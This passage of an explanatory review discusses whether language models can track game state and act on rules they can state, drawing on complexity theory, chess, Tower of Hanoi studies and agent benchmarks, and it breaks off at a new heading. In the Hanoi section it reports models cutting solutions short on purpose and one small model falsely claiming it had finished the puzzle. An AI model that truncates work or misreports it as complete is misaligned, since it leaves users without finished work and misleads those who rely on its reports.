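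A person follows a list of swaps one at a time, so twice as many swaps take twice as many steps. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer does its calculations for all the tokens at once, using results from the layer below. A network with 40 layers therefore does 40 successive rounds of calculation, whether the list contains ten swaps or ten thousand. A longer list only adds calculations within each round.

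The network can save rounds by combining consecutive swaps. Swapping 1 with 3 and then 3 with 5 is the same as a single rearrangement that moves the cup in position 1 to 5, the cup in 5 to 3 and the cup in 3 to 1. If the network combines the swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, eight swaps take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, but a network has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list will still need more rounds than it can carry out.

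Some problems have a shortcut that takes the same number of rounds however long the list is. For example, you can tell whether a light is on after a thousand flips of its switch by counting the flips and checking whether the total is even. There is also a shortcut based on counting for three cups, but probably none for five.

### TC⁰ and NC¹

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen in sequence.

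TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1, which makes counting easy. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, as it does when a network combines swaps in pairs. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and most researchers believe it also contains others, but nobody has proved it.

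Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers whose internal numbers grow in precision no faster than the logarithm of the input's length can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) combined this result with David Barrington's 1980s theorem that tracking five shuffled objects is complete for NC¹. "Complete" means that a simple, fixed-depth translation can turn any problem in NC¹ into a question about five shuffled objects. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class, no single transformer of this kind can track five objects through lists of shuffles of every length.

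The same limit applies to S4 and Mamba, newer architectures that keep a running summary of the text and that some researchers had expected to track state better. It doesn't apply to older recurrent networks, which update their summary one token at a time and so take more steps on longer text. But those steps can't easily run in parallel, so these networks are slow to train on large amounts of text.

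Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on a close relative of the five-cup problem. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer, while a recurrent network needed only one layer at every length. However, the transformer and Mamba also needed more layers for a comparison problem that is in TC⁰. Either transformers can't solve everything in TC⁰, or training fails to find the fixed-depth solution. So when a transformer fails on a long list, the limit in the theorem is not necessarily the cause.

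### The same problem on a chessboard

Chess can encode the five cups if the game record uses two-square notation, which doesn't name the pieces. Merrill and colleagues start from a position with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays

```
a8a7   c8c6   a7c7   c6a6   c7c8   a6a8
```

while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. The text is the same whichever pieces stand on the two squares, so the only way to find the rook is to follow every swap. Tracking a chess position in this notation is therefore also complete for NC¹. The proof ignores the rule that repeated positions can end a game in a draw, since otherwise the swapping could not go on indefinitely.

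Standard notation may be easier to follow because it names the piece that moves. Nf3, for example, shows that a knight is now on f3, whatever the earlier moves were. This may be one reason GPT-4.1 played more legal moves when its prompt gave the game in standard notation.

A transformer could still track a 40-move game. The theorem concerns a single network and lists of unlimited length, and for any fixed length a deep enough network can track the changes. Each swap above takes 12 half-moves, so a 40-move game has room for only six. Combining 80 half-moves in pairs takes seven rounds, and large language models have dozens of layers, although each round may need more than one layer.

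Ordinary games also allow shortcuts. To work out which piece is on d4, a network could find the last move that ended there, then the move that brought the piece to its previous square, and so on back to the start of the game. The number of lookups depends on how many times that piece has moved, usually only a few. This may help explain why, in Acher's tests, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct didn't make more illegal moves as games went on, even without a chain of thought.

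### The methods that trained models use

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether trained transformers combine changes in pairs or follow them one at a time. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track three or five objects through lists of 100 rearrangements. They then changed the first rearrangement in a list, restored the original activations for part of the list at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. This shows which parts of the list still affect the answer at each layer.

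The models showed no sign of following the list step by step. In some models, the stretch of early tokens that no longer mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer combines blocks of rearrangements into longer blocks. Other models first computed whether the whole list amounted to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects. They then combined blocks to find the right arrangement among those left.

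Which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and its starting parameters, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. Models that used the even-or-odd shortcut generally did worse on longer lists. With both methods, accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training lists and then dropped steeply. A transformer can evidently learn an efficient way to track changes, but it may work only on lists up to about the length of those it was trained on.

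In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) compared a transformer with three newer recurrent architectures: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. They trained networks of about 3 to 43 million parameters on 10 million chess games from Lichess, written in two-square notation. After every half-move, the network had to output everything a FEN line records as 75 labels, and one wrong label made the whole answer wrong.

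The tests used 10,000 new human games, 10,000 games of random legal moves, and 10,000 random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at the two smallest sizes, and on human games they were nearly perfect by about 8 million parameters. At the larger sizes, all four architectures did well on human games. The table shows the percentage of positions that were completely correct, as a range from the worst architecture to the best.

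| Parameters | Human games | Random games of the same lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 17–21 million | 99.85–99.94 | 92.51–98.06 |
| 35–43 million | 99.95–99.99 | 96.60–99.03 |

The largest networks all got at most about one in 2,000 positions from human games wrong. The transformer among them had only six layers, so the architecture is clearly no obstacle to tracking an ordinary game. But Walker and Lyons gave their networks the correct position after every move in training, whereas next-token prediction provides only the next move. Their result therefore doesn't show that a transformer will learn to track the position from game records alone.

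The random games revealed weaknesses that the human games had not. On the full-length random games, which run longer than human ones, the best network was right about 80 percent of the time. The largest Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell from 98.71 percent on the shortened random games to 61.19 percent on the full-length ones. Some of the drop may come from the move counters, since very long games require numbers that are rare in the training data.

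Walker and Lyons also tried simpler versions of the recurrent networks that can change their running summary in fewer ways. On the shortened random games, the full SLiCE beat its simpler version by 5 to 22 percentage points, and Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3 to 13. Gated DeltaNet's advantage over its simpler version disappeared at the largest size. The experiments therefore support the theoretical result that the form of the update matters, although it matters less as networks grow.

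### Writing the state down

A chain of thought gets around the limit on rounds. With the cups, a model could write the ball's position after every swap:

```
start            ball at 1
swap 1 and 3     ball at 3
swap 3 and 5     ball at 5
swap 2 and 4     ball at 5
swap 5 and 2     ball at 2
```

A network with a few layers can easily work out each line, because it depends only on the line before it and one new swap. The network runs again for every token it writes, and each run can use what the earlier runs produced. Writing a thousand lines therefore gives the model at least a thousand steps in sequence. The theorem still limits what the model can work out before it writes the next token, but no longer the length of the list it can follow.

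In chess, the model would write out the board after every half-move. If a board takes 50 tokens, a 40-move game needs about 4,000, which is small for current reasoning models. The text serves as the persistent, updatable record that Marcus says language models lack. But the model has to copy and update that record correctly every time, so how long a game it can follow depends on how many simple steps it can carry out without a mistake.

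### Carrying out a plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this by having models keep a running total. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The experimenters supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

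All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5 percent per turn. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no more knowledge on turn 15 than on turn 1.

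Small differences in accuracy matter a lot over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect record falls to one half is

steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error if it is 99 percent accurate on each step, 693 steps at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. These figures come from solving LeCun's formula for accumulating errors for the number of steps, so they rest on the same assumptions. LeCun concluded that long answers are bound to go wrong, but Sinha and colleagues point out that a gain too small to notice on a short test can let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

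### When errors lead to more errors

The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, so their errors were not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with their own, some deliberately wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect there if the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

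This is direct evidence that a model's own mistakes can cause further mistakes. One would expect this of a model trained to continue text in the most likely way, since a record full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. Karvonen suggested a similar explanation for why his chess model played worse after a senseless opening.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 that wrote a chain of thought were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed the chains of thought from earlier turns, so each turn started fresh, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

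Deleting older turns from the input helped models without a chain of thought. This works here because a model needs only the latest total, but it would not work with a chess move list unless the harness also supplied the current board. Asking models to recheck their total was less useful. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context, and the Qwen reasoning models often made mistakes while checking.

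Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model they tested managed more than six words. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

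The theoretical limit can't explain why the models failed without a chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding a list of numbers is a problem in TC⁰, and the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. They therefore repeated the test with two-by-two matrix multiplication, where order does matter. Without a chain of thought, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices, so the models were failing on lists far too short for the theorem to matter.

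### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long tasks concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. As in chess, a program can check every move.

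*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example that resembles an illegal chess move. Qwen3-4B, a small model, got the first 22 moves of the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle right. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It kept making invalid moves until move 63, where it claimed that all the disks had reached the target peg, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested larger reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but all the models failed almost completely beyond a certain size, usually at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee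 and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the tests:

- A solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
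- In a puzzle about crossing a river, the versions with six or more pairs of people had no solution, but the scoring still counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same objection.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

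In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that the token limit can't explain the other failures, because the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They also ruled out random sampling as the main cause, since DeepSeek-R1 did no better at temperature zero. They did not allow programs because they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

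The reply about token limits is convincing, because a model that makes an illegal move at move 40 has not run out of space. But the programs show that the models knew how to solve the puzzle and failed to carry out the solution. Sinha and colleagues also read the results this way, noting that the models began by following the correct plan. A failure of execution would also explain why giving the models the method made no difference, at least for a puzzle this famous.

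A sudden collapse doesn't require any change in ability, because the length of the solution doubles with each disk. With ordinary sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, that would mean an error rate of 0.67 percent per move, and the same rate would give

```
disks                  7       8       9       10
moves                127     255     511    1,023
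complete solutions   43%     18%      3%     0.1%
```

Accumulating errors don't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would not depend on the number of disks. In the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it went wrong after about four. Giving the models the method also didn't help with a checkers puzzle, which they could not solve even when it took only 24 moves. These solutions are too short for small errors to build up, so the models must also have had trouble with the rules or the plan. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river puzzle is rarer on the web, which would make this another case of weak performance on unfamiliar problems.

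### Newer models on longer lists

The models in both disputes date from 2025. More recent ones took a test called StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Each problem sets the values of 2 to 16 variables, applies a list of changes and asks for the final values. The researchers made four versions of each list, with the changes in the same places:

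| Change | Example | What decides the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original value | x is 4, and stays 4 | Any mention of x |
| Overwrite | x becomes 2 | The last change to x |
| Add | x becomes x + 5 | Every addition since x was last overwritten |
| Swap | x and y trade values | The whole chain of swaps |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna, did well on the first two versions at every length. They did worse on additions and swaps as the lists grew, falling to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Length alone can't explain this, because the same models handled overwrites in equally long lists. A model can find the last overwrite with a single lookup, but a mistake about one swap can make everything after it wrong.

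In theory, a fixed-depth network can keep the totals that the additions require. Small transformers trained on StateBench alone, with lists of up to 256 changes, learned additions but lost accuracy on longer lists. They never fully learned swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. Gated DeltaNet learned both and stayed accurate on additions for lists of up to 64,000 changes. This supports the view that the transformer architecture makes long state tracking harder to learn, even where no theorem rules it out.

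Smaller pretrained models also did much better when a problem was worded like a familiar test of long-text memory than when the same changes referred to spreadsheet cells. The weakness could matter outside chess. In a set of short Python programs, the researchers found many where changing a variable at almost any step could alter the result, as it can with additions and swaps.

The newest models fall to chance on StateBench after roughly 400 to 4,000 changes, judging by the sizes of the prompts. GPT-5's limit of 2,176 additions is in the same range, although it had only one total to track. A 40-move chess game has 80 half-moves, so if these models still make illegal moves in games of that length, the StateBench limit is unlikely to be the reason.

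## Whether models act on the rules they can state

Models broke the rules of the Tower of Hanoi when they moved the disks themselves, although several could write a correct program to solve it. Similarly, ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight after explaining that queens can't jump over other pieces. If models also fail to act on what they can state in tasks unlike chess, chess notation and long move lists are probably not the cause of the failure.

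There are at least three possible explanations for why a model breaks a rule it can state. For example, a model might illegally capture on d4 with the pinned knight on c6. It may know that players can't expose their own king but fail to retrieve the rule when it picks a move. It may retrieve the rule but fail to connect it with the bishop on b5, the empty square on d7 and the king on e8. Or it may make the connection, but a habit, such as taking an undefended pawn, outweighs the rule.

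The kind of help that works should depend on why a model breaks a rule it can state. If the model fails to retrieve the rule, a reminder should fix the problem. If it can't connect the rule to the current position, it needs the missing fact, for instance that d7 is empty. If it defaults to a familiar action, its errors should favour that action, and removing whatever prompts the action should help more than adding information.

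### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. They then had to identify, produce or edit examples of the concepts. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

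The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, because the model gives answers that would show understanding in a person but can't use the concept. They report a failure rate of 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The first figure is on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so about 28 percent of those answers were wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues' table applies this scale only to judging examples, so the models seem to have failed 40 percent of the other tasks. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, puts that figure at 20 percent because it halves all three error rates to correct for the scale, which it says inflates them.

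The post's main objection is that the study has no human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also use it, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's author still expects people would do better than the models, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

Another of their tests needs no comparison with people. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own output in a separate query. The two answers conflicted 11 percent of the time overall, 32 percent for GPT-4o and only 1.5 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed more of the editing tasks, 52 percent against 36.

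These error rates don't show the cause, because a model can make the same mistake by never using its definition or by misjudging whether a word fits it. The rhyme example is more informative because GPT-4o could apply the rule to the same words afterwards. It probably either didn't use the rule while writing or gave a higher probability to words that broke it.

### Zhang's split-brain account

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, proposes that this gap is built into language models. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger. Yet it could explain how to compare decimals, and it got the same comparison right when it used the numbers as a teaching example. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome" and gives three causes:

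- A model's representation of a token averages over the contexts in which the token appears. The text "9.11" may be a decimal or a software version, and version 9.11 does come after version 9.9.
- The feed-forward layers, which transform each token's activations separately, can only approximate exact operations such as subtraction.
- Next-token training treats the description of a procedure and the results of using it as separate texts to predict, so nothing makes the description guide the calculation.

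The evidence that the two abilities are separate inside the network relies on t-SNE, a method that flattens data with many dimensions into a two-dimensional picture. Zhang acknowledges that such pictures may miss relevant structure. Even if descriptions and calculations form separate clusters, one could still influence the other.

Zhang also concludes that these networks cannot execute rules reliably, which is hard to reconcile with the small transformer that tracked human chess games almost perfectly. The analysis excludes tools and explicit reasoning, which Zhang regards as ways around the problem. But Claude got the comparison right when it wrote out the procedure, so the description can evidently guide the calculation. When a model answers immediately and gets the comparison wrong, the error therefore looks like a failure of retrieval.

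### Rotten food and the stairs out of the dungeon

In *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), models played six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models about beginners' mistakes. GPT-4o correctly answered that rotten food can kill and that climbing the stairs on the first level ends the game at once, but it made both mistakes in play.

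Paglieri and colleagues graded seven models' answers to five such questions by hand and checked whether each model avoided the mistake in play. Many models never met the relevant situation. In 17 of the 24 cases where one did, the model had answered at least partly correctly beforehand, but it still made the mistake in nine of those. In the other seven cases its answer had been wrong, and it made the mistake in six. Knowing the answer seems to have helped, but it often didn't prevent the mistake.

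Besides the small numbers, the main weakness is that the models could explain themselves when they answered the questions but had to name an action immediately in the game. A player also has to recognise that food is rotten, and the harness kept only the last 16 observations, so a model may have lost track of the food's age. The stairs show a failure to retrieve a rule more clearly, because the game displays the current level.

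Failure to recall rules from training can't explain every broken rule, though. Some models' characters died from overeating even though the prompt had warned against it.

### The best button so far

The strongest evidence for habit comes from a gambling task. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave models a set of buttons that paid random rewards around unknown averages, and 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the best one found so far. A standard algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, presses the button with the highest value:

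value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times that button has been pressed. Untried buttons have an infinite value, so the algorithm tries every button before it repeats one.

The experimenters asked Gemma2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations gave the correct button the highest value in 87 percent of its answers, but it chose that button only 21 percent of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 percent of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64 percent for this greedy choice, but the pattern is the same.

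Schmied and colleagues' printed example shows a problem with the measure. Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values, with the comment "We'll explore these later", then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it. The action matched Gemma's written conclusion, so the mistake was in the reasoning, but the experimenters count this as correct reasoning followed by a wrong action. If many of the other cases are similar, the test is better evidence that the model reasons badly from its own figures than that it acts against its conclusions.

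Still, Gemma's errors were consistent with habit. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, pressed the most frequent button in its history up to 96 percent of the time, even if the reward was poor. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, which is plausible because repetition in text often helps predict what comes next. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly avoided defaulting to the most frequent button but kept choosing the best one it had tried. When the experimenters made it try every button first, so that it no longer had to choose between exploring and sticking with a favourite, it played almost as well as UCB.

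*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reasoned correctly on 13.7 percent of steps and acted on the result in 41.6 percent of those. After the model was trained on an unrelated task, reading scientific papers, the figures rose to 16.5 and 50.3 percent. A random choice among three options would be right a third of the time, so the original model probably failed to complete the calculation in most cases. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models use knowledge they have.

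### Correct facts and the wrong action

The clearest evidence for a failure of binding comes from tests that put both the rule and the facts in the prompt. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 17 fast systems, which choose from a list of actions without writing anything, with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model. The experimenters used situations from household tasks, text adventures, customer service and other settings, and in each they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 percent of wrong actions occurred when the system had answered every factual question correctly.

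Those percentages may exaggerate the problem, because the factual questions didn't always cover everything needed to choose an action. Also, in three simulated environments, between 34 and 96 percent of the actions marked wrong after GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly were as good as the official answer.

To remove these doubts, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the facts fully determined the action. Each prompt contained four ordered rules, an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held, and a history of events that established the facts. The table shows the percentage of correct actions for three of the fast systems.

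| System | History only | History and relevant facts | History and irrelevant facts | Facts without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1 | 97.4 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 96.7 | 70.5 | 99.4 |

These systems could report the relevant facts almost perfectly and could apply the rules to a short list of facts, but they had trouble doing both at once. JEV's accuracy rose to 96.8 percent when it received its own earlier answers to the factual questions, although those answers added no information beyond what it could read in the history. The difficulty was therefore in applying the rules to facts scattered through the text. Not every fast system had this difficulty, since Gemma-4-31B scored 99.1 percent from the history alone.

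For another system, Clef, removing irrelevant facts that pointed towards tempting actions raised accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4 percent. This supports the idea that other influences can outweigh a rule, though here the influence was a cue in the prompt and not necessarily a habit from training.

A more direct test of habit used text adventures whose prompts changed the usual cooking rules. JEV, Clef, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma followed the new rules in 90 to 99 percent of situations, so they could override familiar practice when instructed to. They did worse in customer service, where experimenters edited one field of a record so that company policy required a different action. All four answered every question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22 to 57 percent of matched cases.

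Reasoning in writing seems to help models act on what they know. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 92.8 percent of the 1,200 situations, and it had answered all the relevant factual questions correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of its remaining errors involved misreading the history.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes mistakes that resemble illegal chess moves. The model gpt-oss-20b had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid with walls. In three examples, it walked into a wall although it had correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked.

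They also used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, and inferred from its past choices which positions it preferred. They measured how much worse its actions were than the best action according to those estimates. This gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. But when the model chose among four actions in new positions, their estimate of its preferences predicted only 29 percent of its choices before reasoning and 45 percent afterwards. Some of the gap may therefore be error in the estimate.

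Okcu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different decision, and its choice followed the substituted reasoning. This is evidence against Zhang's claim that nothing connects a model's descriptions to its actions, at least for a model trained to reason before it acts.

### Naming the colour tile

In all the tests so far, the models either already knew the rules or could read them in the prompt. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a model that had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. They used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small model well behind the frontier, and stored its parameters at reduced precision so that it could run on one graphics card. Their best competition score with it was 34.38, far below GPT-6 Astra's result, though the conditions differed.

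In the game LS20, the player has to reach a goal that opens only when a key matches its shape, colour and orientation. The third level introduces a tile that changes the key's colour. The model named the new tile in all four recorded plays, calling it a "color wheel" in one, but in three it walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player stepped on the colour tile before the tile that rotates the key. When the researchers later restarted the level 20 times from saved points, the model visited the colour tile before trying the goal only eight times.

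However, a model can name a tile without stating its rule. It may have noticed that the tile changed colours without working out that the key's colour had to match the goal's. Wrong beliefs about the rules were also common, and a model that follows a false rule it believes is still acting on the rule it would state. Aioanei and colleagues had AI readers examine 109 plays that had stopped at a level, most of them at levels the model had completed in another play. The readers blamed a mistaken theory of the level in 38 plays, a correct idea that the model had abandoned in 13, and acting on an unchecked rule in eight.

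Often the model already had the evidence it needed. In another LS20 play, it printed 17 measurements of how fast its supply of moves was running out. Eight suggested that each move used four units, but three contradicted this. The model adopted the rule anyway and planned 45 moves, but the supply ran out after 22.

To find out what would help, Aioanei and colleagues returned to the point of error in several plays and sampled new replies. They left some prompts unchanged, added five sentences advising the model to check to some, and added a note stating the missed fact to others. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the model's next step matched its step in a successful play.

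| Situation | Unchanged | Advice to check | Missed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control changes object | 88 | 75 | 100 |
| A click places a piece | 47 | 19 | 94 |
| One cell copied wrongly | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| A pattern misread as matching | 15 | 6 | 69 |
| A move from the successful play | 9 | 13 | 25 |

Telling the model to check its work did not help, but telling it the fact it had missed often did. This fits better with a failure to see how a rule applies to the situation than with a failure to recall the rule. The test doesn't clearly separate the two, though, because the advice was general and didn't remind the model of a particular rule. The scoring also doesn't count other good moves.

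The wording of a fact mattered too. In another situation, two automatically generated notes about an action that ended the level had no effect in any of 32 replies, but a person's correction of the model's specific claim worked in 10 of 16.

Better next steps did not lead to clearly higher game scores. Aioanei and colleagues combined such notes with other aids, including test actions and error reports, and ran 975 plays with the package and 975 without it. The average score was 19.19 with it and 18.84 without it. The standard error of the difference was 0.67, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of about one point.

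When four failed plays were restored at chosen points and the model continued ten times from each without help, it completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a correction that seems to work on one retry may have done nothing.

Finally, they trained the model to check its rules more often, using 736 rewritten replies that all contained checks. Among replies that defined a rule, the share that tested it against the game record rose from 18 to 82 percent. But the number of levels the model completed in 30 new games fell from 141 to 55. Its replies had become more than three times as long, while each game was still limited to 48 minutes. The training replies also gave the model no examples of when to skip a check.

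## Whether training on outcomes removes the limits

Aioanei and colleagues trained their model on replies full of checks, and it learned to write checks whether or not they helped it finish a level. Reinforcement learning on outcomes would have rewarded it for finishing levels and let it learn when checking was worth the time. Many researchers expect this kind of training to overcome the limits of next-token prediction, but Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks a model of human text is the wrong starting point.

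### Sutton's objection to imitation

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so a learner needs some way to tell whether an action worked. Text shows what a person did but not whether it was right. When a chatbot says something, it gets no feedback on what it should have said, and its parameters stay the same whatever happens next. Sutton therefore thinks these models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He wants agents that act, observe the result and keep learning from it for as long as they run.

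Patel objected that next-token training consists of making predictions and adjusting after a surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. His answer fits chatbots better than chess models, because a model trained on whole games has to predict Black's reply to each of White's moves, and that reply is a consequence of White's action. Text contains many such consequences, although they follow from other people's actions and the model can't choose which ones it is trained on.

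Patel mainly argued that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and training on reward can reinforce them. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and methods that learn from experience overtake them. One of his examples was AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that beat its predecessor AlphaGo after dropping human knowledge. But AlphaZero could play itself millions of times because a program supplied the rules and the results, and few other activities have such a program.

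In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models a scientific breakthrough but put fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He and Javed had already co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Javed did not object to any amount of pre-training or later training. He said their big disagreement with other developers is over models that stop learning once people start to use them.

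### What a reward can teach

A common method of outcome training, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has a model make several attempts at the same task and compares them:

adjustment = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a puzzle, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts get an adjustment of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

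This makes Patel's argument about a starting point more precise. A model that solves a task 10 percent of the time will succeed at least once in 57 percent of such groups. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it learns from fewer than 1 percent of the groups. A network with random parameters would practically never write a valid proof, so it couldn't start learning from a reward for valid proofs.

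Outcome training can also put much more pressure on a model to stop making illegal moves than next-token prediction does. Ignoring pins raised the invented predictor's loss by only 0.002 nats per move, but if the harness ends a game at the first illegal move, the same model forfeits about 8 percent of its 40-move games.

Training on outcomes is difficult because a game produces only one result for dozens of moves. In the basic method, every token in a lost game gets the same negative adjustment, including the tokens of good moves, so it takes many games to distinguish the illegal move from the good ones. Sutton's solution, temporal difference learning, is to estimate the chance of winning after each move and use changes in that estimate as immediate feedback.

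A model trained on outcomes still outputs a probability for each token, but the probabilities no longer estimate how often people choose each move. McGoldrick contrasts a system that copies grandmasters with one that picks winning moves. In the earlier position, players choose move A 70 percent of the time and move B 30 percent, so the best possible predictor has an average loss of 0.61. Suppose that the players are grandmasters and that B wins more often. A model that has learned from results to play B 99 percent of the time would play better than that predictor, but its average loss on the grandmasters' moves would be 3.23.

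McGoldrick is right that "next-token predictor" describes only the form of a model trained on outcomes. Some arguments against prediction concern that form and still apply. For example, a model that gives illegal moves any probability will sometimes play one if a program samples from its output. Arguments that depend on the training target no longer apply, including the claim that a model that matches its data must also match the players' mistakes.

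### A stall in chess

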